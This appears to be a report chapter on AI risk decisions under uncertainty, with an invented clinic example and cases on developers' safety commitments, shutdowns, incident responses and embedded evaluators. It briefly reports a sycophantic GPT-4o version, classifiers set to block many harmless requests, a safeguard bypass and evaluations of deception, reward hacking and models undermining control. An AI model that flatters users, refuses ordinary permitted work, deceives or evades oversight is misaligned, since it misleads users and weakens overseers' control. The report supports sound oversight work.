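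The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If it falls on the nurses, they have to find 200 urgent messages in their spare time, and the supplier has no reason to help. If it falls on the project manager, he or she will probably find the staff for a proper check within days. The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o bore the burden of proof and had no measurement to offer.

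Putting the burden of proof on those who want to keep a system running also has drawbacks. It gives them a reason to call weak evidence sufficient, and it can keep a useful system out of service indefinitely, since nobody can prove that a system is harmless. Someone therefore has to state how much evidence is enough, and a rough calculation of harms and losses can help.

### Comparing the expected costs

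The expected cost of an option is the average of its costs in each possible case, weighted by how probable each case is. With two cases, and p as the probability of the worse one:

expected cost = p × cost in the worse case + (1 − p) × cost in the better case

Suppose the director considers only two cases, one in which the assistant misses 4% of the group's urgent messages and one in which it misses 20%. Each missed urgent message costs 10,000 units, counting harm to the patient, extra treatment and legal claims. Having nurses read the messages costs 15,000 units a week and still leaves one urgent message missed. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

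| Weekly cost | If the assistant misses 4% | If the assistant misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant alone | 2 misses: 20,000 | 10 misses: 100,000 |
| Nurses read all the group's messages | 15,000 plus 1 miss: 25,000 | 15,000 plus 1 miss: 25,000 |

Leaving the assistant alone has an expected cost of 20,000 + 80,000p, while nurse reading costs 25,000. The break-even probability is therefore p = 6.25%, above which nurse reading is cheaper.

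A sceptical director might give the worse case, a 20% rate, only a 20% chance. Leaving the assistant alone would then cost 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 36,000 a week on average, compared with 25,000 for nurse reading. The director should therefore choose nurse reading despite thinking the worse case is unlikely. The log entry put the chance that the rate was above 8% at 70%. If the director gave the 20% rate a 70% chance, leaving the assistant alone would cost 76,000 a week on average. Nurse reading costs less on either estimate, so the two sides can agree on what to do without first agreeing on the facts.

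Given the break-even probability from these figures, leaving the assistant unchecked makes sense only to someone who is at least 93.75% sure that the general rate holds for this group.

The method requires a probability and a value for every outcome, and most of these are guesses here. The next table varies one guess at a time while holding the probability of the worse case at 20%.

| Changed guess | Leave alone | Nurse reading | Break-even probability |
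|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 25,000 | 6.25% |
| A miss costs 5,000, not 10,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| Reading costs 30,000, not 15,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 | 25% |
| Reading leaves 2 misses, not 1 | 36,000 | 35,000 | 18.75% |
| The worse rate is 8%, not 20% | 24,000 | 25,000 | 25% |

Three of the four changes reverse the sceptical director's answer, though none would reverse it for someone who gave the worse case a 70% chance. The director should therefore check the guesses before relying on the result, starting with the cost of a miss, which is the hardest to defend. If one miss in 50 leads to serious harm, and that harm accounts for the whole cost, then 10,000 units per miss implies a cost of 500,000 for each seriously harmed patient. Anyone who finds that too low should raise the cost per miss. Above 15,000, nurse reading is cheaper even if the assistant misses only 4%.

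Expected cost can mislead even when the guesses are good. The network pays for the nurses, while the misses harm patients who write in a second language, and the sum counts a unit of cost to the network as equal to a unit of harm to those patients. The method is also unreliable for very rare disasters. If a failure would cost a billion units, a probability of one in a million adds 1,000 to the expected cost and one in ten thousand adds 100,000, and usually nobody can tell which probability is right.

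### What an answer would be worth

Before paying for a test, the director can work out the most that its result could save:

value of perfect information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of choosing after learning the answer

With a 20% chance of the worse case, the best choice now is nurse reading, at 25,000 a week. If the director knew the true rate, the nurses would read only in the worse case, and the average cost would be 0.2 × 25,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 21,000. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth 4,000 a week. An audit costing 6,000 every week would cost more than it saved, but a single test costing 10,000 would pay for itself in the third week.

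Information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. At a 70% chance of the worse case, it is worth only 1,500 a week, because the nurses will probably have to keep reading regardless of the test result. It is worth the most, about 4,700 a week, at the break-even probability, where the director finds it hardest to choose.

At the clinics, the safer option also answers the open question. If nurses read every message for three weeks, they will find about 150 urgent ones, enough to tell 4% from 20%. This can justify the reading even for a director who gives the worse case only a 3% chance. For that director, reading costs an extra 2,600 a week, or 7,800 over the three weeks. Knowing the answer then saves an average of 2,250 a week, which recovers the cost within another four weeks if the supplier does not change the model in the meantime.

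The formula omits the value of unexpected discoveries, which the nurses might well make while reading 15,000 messages. It also omits the cost of waiting. If the true rate is 20%, each week the assistant runs unchecked while people design a better test costs 75,000 more than nurse reading would have.

### When nobody trusts the probability

Some decision rules do without the probability. Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight:

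regret = cost of the option − lowest cost of any option in the same case

The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the director leaves the assistant alone and the rate turns out to be 20%, the regret is 100,000 − 25,000 = 75,000. If the nurses read everything and the rate turns out to be 4%, the regret is 5,000. These are the largest regrets for the two options, so under this rule the director would have the nurses read everything.

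Minimax regret requires a complete list of options and a loss for each option in every case. Its result depends too much on which options are listed. Suppose option A has a loss of 10 in the good case and 30 in the bad case, while option B has losses of 25 and 18. A's largest regret is 12 and B's is 15, so the rule selects A. Now add option C, with a loss of 40 in the good case and 5 in the bad case. A's largest regret rises to 25, B's stays at 15, and C's is 30. The rule now selects B, although the losses for A and B haven't changed and it would never select C. A manager could therefore get a preferred result by adding a bad option to the list.

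A precautionary rule assumes the worse case until the evidence rules it out:

choose the option with the lowest cost in the worst case that remains possible

This too favours the nurses, at 25,000 against 100,000. It needs no probabilities, but somebody must decide which bad cases are credible and what evidence would rule them out. If the nurses find six misses in 150 urgent messages, they have ruled out a miss rate of 20% for practical purposes, but not 8%. A director who must also rule out 8% will need a longer check, and no check can rule out every possible fault.

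The rule also takes no account of how unlikely the worst case is or how much caution costs. Suppose nurse reading cost 85,000 a week, or 95,000 with the remaining miss. An organisation following the rule would still choose nurse reading because leaving the assistant alone could cost 100,000, even if that worse case had only a 1% chance and leaving the assistant alone would cost 20,800 on average. Caution can also have its own worst case. If the nurses come from the team that answers urgent calls, other patients wait longer, and the organisation should count that harm too.

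Precaution works best when it takes little money or effort, is reversible, and prevents very large or permanent harm. Expected loss is the better guide when an organisation has reasonably reliable counts and faces the same decision many times. At the clinics, all the rules lead to the same decision for anyone who gives the worse case more than a 6.25% chance, so the director can act without settling which rule is best.

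### Two companies that assumed the worse case

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, though it was not sure the model needed them. Its safety policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model could do this. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at related test tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Testing takes longer as a model gets closer to the capability threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had and continued testing.

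Anthropic had prepared for this. Its previous model was safely below the threshold but had improved, so the company had decided to apply the stricter protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected the first version to have faults that would only show up in use. The protections included tighter security to prevent theft of the model, and programs that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons.

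The conditions suited a precautionary rule. The possible harm was enormous and permanent. The precaution used extra computing power and wrongly blocked some questions from honest users, but it let Anthropic release the model on schedule, and the company could remove it if tests later showed the model was below the threshold. The decision therefore shows that Anthropic would accept moderate drawbacks for the sake of caution, but not that it would have held back an important product on the same evidence.

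OpenAI has made similar decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity.

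The second classification led to a dispute over which safeguards it required. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said these safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

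Even on OpenAI's reading, it was cautious about only one of two open questions. It assumed the model might be dangerous at hacking because it could not rule that out. If it had treated long-range independence the same way, the lack of a test for it would have been a reason to apply the safeguards. A precautionary label protects people only through the measures that come with it. A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by listing those measures before it classifies a model.

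### Acting on a forecast

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain.

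Zinner explains that a forecast can be a better basis for a decision than benchmark results, which show a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened. A company that waits for those results therefore decides too late. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

The observed figures were also too close to the threshold to settle the matter. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. The measurements were too imprecise for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to justify a safety decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible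 that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. AP (2026) reported that by November METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Acting on a forecast gives an organisation more time to respond, but the forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it kept its forecasts out of METR's published assessment. Without knowing what the company predicted, outsiders cannot find out later whether it was right. A developer could fix this by publishing a figure and a date for the acceleration it expects, such as a doubling by the following June.

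It was also unclear what the declaration obliged Anthropic to do. The company's policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, but the company said in the filing it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Staff reviewed the account. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the user instead. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral.

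In February 2026, eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. The victims were the user's mother and half-brother at home, and five students and a teacher at a school. The user then died by suicide. OpenAI discovered only after the shooting that the user had opened a second account.

The parties dispute how OpenAI reached its decision. Lawsuits by victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police. Further suits in September 2026 allege that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI replied that the department's head played no part in the decision and that public relations was not a factor (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued, but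 no court has tested its allegations, and OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was.

The rule itself is open to examination. It put the burden of proof on those who wanted to call the police, and it required the threat to be both credible and imminent. An expected-cost rule would recommend a referral if

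probability of an attack × chance that the police would prevent it × harm of the attack > harm of a needless referral

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and the police would prevent one in four of the attacks they are warned about, then a referral is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 2,500. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones give a threshold far below "credible and imminent".

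On the same numbers, a company might hesitate to make a referral. At a probability of 1 in 2,500, it would send the police to about 2,500 people for every one who was planning an attack, and prevent one attack in every 10,000 referrals. Some of the others would be writing fiction, and some would be ill and might come to harm when armed officers arrived. People who feared a report might also stop confiding violent thoughts to anyone. The threshold for referral should account for these harms, and should be higher if they are large. OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how many needless referrals a looser rule would have produced. The shooting alone does not prove that the decision was unreasonable given what staff knew in June.

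The requirement of imminence is harder to defend. A threat that is months away can be just as deadly as one for tomorrow, and it leaves more time to learn more. When there is time, the sensible response to a doubtful case is to gather information, for instance by asking a specialist in assessing violent threats. The ban instead left OpenAI with less information, because the company did not notice the user's second account and so could no longer see what the user was writing.

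OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. It also accepts that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account.

### Triggers fixed in advance

People judge evidence differently once they know what they stand to lose from it. An organisation can guard against this by setting triggers, which are observations it agrees in advance will oblige it to act. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same order in standard risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the risk with them.

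The clinics can use the costs to decide when to act. If the assistant's true miss rate is r, leaving it alone costs 50 × r × 10,000 a week, which exceeds the 25,000 for nurse reading when r is above 5%. In 150 urgent messages, 5% would be 7.5 misses. The director could therefore write on 16 March: "If the nurses find eight or more misses in the first 150 urgent messages, they keep reading until the supplier changes the assistant and it passes a new check. If they find seven or fewer, they stop." The head of nursing counts the misses, and the director acts on the result within a day.

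This trigger will sometimes be wrong. If the true rate is 4%, there is about a one in four chance of eight or more misses, and the nurses would keep reading unnecessarily, at a cost of 5,000 a week. If the true rate is 20%, there is almost no chance of seven or fewer misses, so the nurses are very unlikely to stop when they should continue. That balance is reasonable because wrongly stopping would cost 75,000 a week.

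AI developers have written triggers of this kind into their safety policies, and there is good evidence that they loosen them. In August 2025, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to such models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns,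 but the policies are public and anyone can compare the versions.

The pressure also affects how people judge whether a trigger has been met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the harsher the consequence of a trigger, the more tempted people are to conclude that it has not been met. Smaller steps, such as extra safeguards, may therefore be more dependable than a single rule that stops everything.

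The companies argue in their defence that rules written early are often bad. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had published no such definition when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to set the best legal standards in advance. Revision can also replace a bad rule with a stricter one. OpenAI, for example, would have needed a new rule to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

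Both arguments are sound, so a rule change should be judged by the reason for it. New evidence about the danger is a good reason, but inconvenience is not. Competition is harder to classify. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended dropping the pause by saying that rivals were "blazing ahead". A pause may protect nobody if less careful companies carry on, so competition does bear on the danger. But any company in a race can make this argument, including the leader, and can make it again whenever a promise becomes hard to keep.

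An organisation can allow for honest revision of its rules by changing them only between decisions. When a rule would stop someone's project, the organisation can require someone else to approve any loosening of that rule. It can also apply the old and new rules to the same case and publish both results, so others can see what the change allowed.

Suppose the nurses at the clinics find nine misses, and the project manager proposes raising the limit to ten because winter is busy. The director should refuse, because the danger hasn't changed. If the supplier instead argues that the doctor who decided which messages were urgent got two of the nine wrong, that would be new evidence, and it might bring the count down to seven. But the director should have a second doctor check a sample of all the messages the nurses read, because rechecking only the nine misses can lower the count but never raise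 it.

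## Limiting, withdrawing or pausing a system in time

The director has promised that if the clinics' nurses find eight misses, they will keep reading until the supplier changes the assistant. The network can do this at once because the nurses are already reading. Most other ways of limiting a system depend on something that takes time to arrange, such as a spare model, trained staff or a contract, and the response has to be complete before the harm becomes unacceptable.

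The times below are rough and assume that the preparation is complete.

| Action | Time to take effect | Main cost | How easily undone | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Hours | Little money, but users have to protect themselves | Easily, though some distrust may remain | Contact details and a draft notice |
| Add human review | Hours to days | Staff time for as long as it lasts | Easily | Trained people whom managers can release from other work |
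| Restrict features or users | Minutes to hours | Some people lose a service | Easily | A separate switch for each feature and group |
| Route some requests to a safer model | Minutes | Weaker answers, and harmless requests diverted by mistake | Easily | A second model already running and a tested filter |
| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Recent improvements go and old faults return | Easily, while both versions exist | The earlier version, with its settings |
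| Full shutdown | Minutes | The whole service | The switch is easy to reverse, but the backlog is not | Someone on duty with authority to stop the system, and a manual fallback |
| Delay the next system | At once, but current users gain nothing | Lost income and later benefits | Easily | Written release conditions and a schedule with slack |

A milder measure can take longer to arrange than a shutdown. Someone can switch off the clinics' assistant in minutes, but finding extra nurses to check its work may take days. An organisation can shut a system down first and arrange something less disruptive while it is off, provided that the fallback is safer than the faulty system. That might not be true at the clinics. The assistant misses perhaps 4% of urgent messages, but without it nurses would read messages in order of arrival, which would delay most of the urgent ones. An urgent message sent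 at noon would wait behind everything sent that morning.

An organisation can roll back a model only if the earlier version is still available and works with its current software. If it uses another company's model, the developer may have retired that version, so the contract should state how long each version will stay available. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day even though the previous version was ready.

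Stopping should also be easier than restarting. The clinics could let any senior nurse suspend the assistant until the next morning, but require the medical director's approval to bring it back. Some of these stops will be unnecessary. That is tolerable when the result is a slow evening, but if the system dispatches ambulances, it would be wiser to require a second person to agree to the stop. If harm can spread within minutes, even a nurse on duty may be too slow, and the organisation needs a circuit breaker that halts the system automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices swing violently.

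### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, an organisation gives a system to a few people first and expands access as it learns. Suppose a bank has 300,000 customers, and its new budgeting assistant gives one user in 1,000 advice that leaves them unable to pay the rent. Releasing the assistant to everyone would harm about 300 people. A first stage of 300 customers would harm 0.3 people on average, but there would be only a 26% chance of even one case for the bank to notice. This is because the chance of no cases among n customers is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each customer's chance of being harmed. With 3,000 customers, the chance of at least one case rises to 95%, but about three people would be harmed. The first stage therefore has to be large enough to reveal the fault, and the bank should be ready to compensate the people it harms.

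The calculation holds only if staff would recognise a case and the first customers resemble the rest, but volunteers are often more confident with technology than later customers. A stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If rent is due monthly, a two-week trial could miss it. Early approval can also mislead, as it did with GPT-4o.

Anthropic had another reason for restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry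 time to prepare, with partners able to repair flaws before attackers had a model capable of finding them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model but announced no plans to sell it.

On 9 June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer the flagged ones instead. *Behold Mythos!* lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building the most advanced AI among the flagged subjects.

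Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It expected complaints, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that the company planned to reduce these mistakes after launch. In early data from the company, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so up to one in 20 involved the weaker model, but the figure does not measure how many of those sessions were dangerous. A programmer checking their own code for security flaws will meet the filter far more often than someone planning a holiday.

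The weeks before the general release were useful because Anthropic spent them on safeguards. Without that work, a delay would only have postponed the danger. In the last month, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the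 next day.

Anthropic could not shut out some of its users without shutting out all of them. Separate controls for countries, customers and features cost money to build, and most may never be used. Without them, though, a company may have to cut off everyone because of a problem with one group.

Anthropic said the danger was small. In its tests, several less capable models, including some from rivals, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can repeat the comparison. The tests came after the order, and a brief suspension can be sensible while people find out how serious a problem is, because it can be reversed, but nineteen days is a long time for a problem of that size.

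Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for rating such bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If companies and governments agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could more easily match the response to the danger.

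Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The order did not cover older Claude models, so customers whose software still worked with one could switch back. If the suspension had come after a year of use, it could have stopped work at any business without such a fallback.

### What nobody can take back

A developer cannot recall published model weights, but it can remove the download, publish a warning and offer a corrected version. NIST's guidance on generative AI recommends planning what to tell people when withdrawing a system, including an open-source model, and covering the reasons, any workarounds and the alternatives. These steps help a hospital that wants to replace a faulty model, but they don't protect people from someone who chooses to keep using the dangerous version. Any staged release therefore has to happen before the weights are published, for example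 by letting outsiders use the model on the developer's own servers.

Dependence on a system is harder to foresee. Suppose a county replaces its night-time advice line for carers with a chatbot and lets the six staff go. Two years later, it discovers that the chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. The county can switch it off in a minute, but carers who call at night will then reach nobody until new staff are hired and trained, which will take months. Managers may leave a dangerous system running because stopping it looks worse. The county would have had more options if it had kept two of the staff, or had built the chatbot to pass every question about medicines to a pharmacist.

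### What NIST asks for

Two items in NIST's voluntary *AI RMF Core* (2023) deal directly with these problems. MANAGE 2.3 calls for organisations to follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. MANAGE 2.4 calls for them to have and use mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for the people responsible to understand their roles. Superseding a system means bypassing it, for instance by sending its work to a person.

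Much of the response to a risk is the same whatever the cause, so an organisation can prepare that part without knowing what will go wrong. Somebody takes charge, limits or stops the system, keeps the service going by other means and tells the people affected.

NIST's *Manage*, part of an online companion to the framework, lists reasons to bypass or switch off a system, including a risk above the organisation's limits, a problem it lacks the means to fix, and a danger that will arrive before any workable remedy. The guidance recommends backup systems, thresholds for action, a review of the causes, and criteria for putting a corrected system back into use. It also advises preserving material for investigators and courts. An engineer who restores an old version in a hurry may overwrite the records of what happened, but copying the logs automatically avoids this problem.

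Neither item sets a time limit, so a firm could claim to meet MANAGE 2.4 with a shutdown procedure that takes a month. A deployer should add its own limit, such as "within 30 minutes, at any hour". NIST is revising the framework.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. One finding was that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only". In the participants' judgement, many organisations have never tested their plans, staff may have forgotten their training, and doubt about who is in charge wastes time. The report includes no survey of how many organisations have these problems.

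The cheapest way to rehearse is a tabletop exercise, in which people take roles in an imagined crisis and discuss what they would do. Facilitators advance the story with scripted messages called injects and debrief participants at the end. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exercise usually lasts from a few hours to a few days, and that facilitators give participants too much information to imitate the stress of an emergency.

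At the clinics, the imagined crisis could begin at 18:40 on a Friday, when a receptionist reports that three patients have called about unanswered messages. At 18:50 the supplier mentions that it updated the model at 17:00. At 19:00 the medical director's phone goes to voicemail. An observer records when someone first suspects the assistant, when someone decides to stop it, and when the group agrees who will sort the queue. If the group spends 25 minutes arguing about whether the deputy may act, the clinics can prevent that delay by adding a sentence to the plan that settles the question.

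A tabletop exercise tests communication and decisions, but nobody touches the software. The network also needs a live drill, in which someone turns off the ranking for two hours on a quiet afternoon and the nurses sort messages by hand. A colleague can watch the hidden ranking in case it flags an emergency. Suppose each nurse sorts 60 messages an hour. Fifteen nurses would sort 900 an hour, but on a busy Monday 1,250 arrive each hour, so 2,800 would be unread after eight hours. The network would then know to arrange extra nurses in advance. The drill should include switching the assistant back on, because restoring a system can fail too.

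There is little research on whether tabletop exercises improve real responses. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and included 14 in their review of exercises in computing. Only three addressed how to assess the participants. Six discussed how well the exercise itself had worked, but none reported using a specific research method to find out. Even so, a rehearsal is worth an afternoon if it reveals a practical problem, such as a telephone that nobody answers.

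### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to AI incidents by companies, courts, regulators and others. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract the responses and sort them into 32 types. The model found no response in 2,803 entries. The shares below are out of the 6,893 entries it classified, and the ranges are across the three databases.

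| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance, including delay | 3.3–4.4% |

An entry can contain several responses. Lawsuits reach the news more often than quiet repairs do, so companies probably limit their systems more often than the figures suggest. The labels are also imperfect. CNET, a technology news site, paused its AI-written articles after errors were found, but neither of the two entries the researchers examined on the case had the restriction label. An entry about ChatGPT received that label because the article mentioned a different tool that Apple had suspended. The study records announcements as well as completed actions, and does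 not measure whether any of them came in time or reduced harm.

The figure for denial and delay is almost certainly too low, because journalists rarely have anything to report when a company says nothing. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined one of the same databases using a much narrower measure, counting only official public responses from a developer or deployer. Since the database began recording these responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Incidents with a known developer and deployer were no more likely than others to lead to accountability, and many involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response.

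An organisation can delay a remedy by denying responsibility, even when the facts are simple. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline admitted that this was misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but refused to give him the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

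A company can also limit a system while disputing the complaint. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, although it said it believed it was complying with European privacy law. It restored the service that spring, after correcting several of the violations the authority had identified.

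As far as the reports show, CNET set no condition for ending its pause. In January it told staff it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. If CNET had published what had to change before a restart, readers could have checked whether it had changed. The pause also didn't fix the AI-written stories already online, and the site eventually corrected more than half of them.

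## Outside reviewers and reports to authorities

An organisation that keeps its own uncertainty log, reviews its own monitoring data and sets its own triggers is usually the only one that can see how well it does these things. Outside reviewers can check the work if the organisation gives them access, and authorities can require it to report some of the facts.

### What an outsider can see and say

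An outside reviewer has no launch date to meet and no manager whose earlier decision might look bad. The reviewer can also publish a disagreement under agreed terms, whereas an employee who published one would often break a confidentiality agreement.

Outside reviewers can help even by just reading a company's documents carefully. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) judged that the survey was weak evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests supported it, as did the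 lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Someone inside the company who already believed the conclusion would have had little reason to look for these flaws.

However, reviewers can miss a lot if they see only documents and finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on procedures that can't be checked by testing the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. The break-in at Hugging Face came from models at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do evaluation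 work inside companies, but the Hugging Face example supports it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for outside review on the grounds that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the material would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions. How much the public learns depends on how much the evaluators see and how much they may repeat.

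### METR inside Anthropic, and four assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems or records. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field, Anthropic promised to bring in such assessors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. It compares the team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks.

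OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares Anthropic's terms with those of the two OpenAI agreements whose conditions are best known. It uses Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
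|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| What the company may remove from a report | Material in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
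| What the assessor may say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

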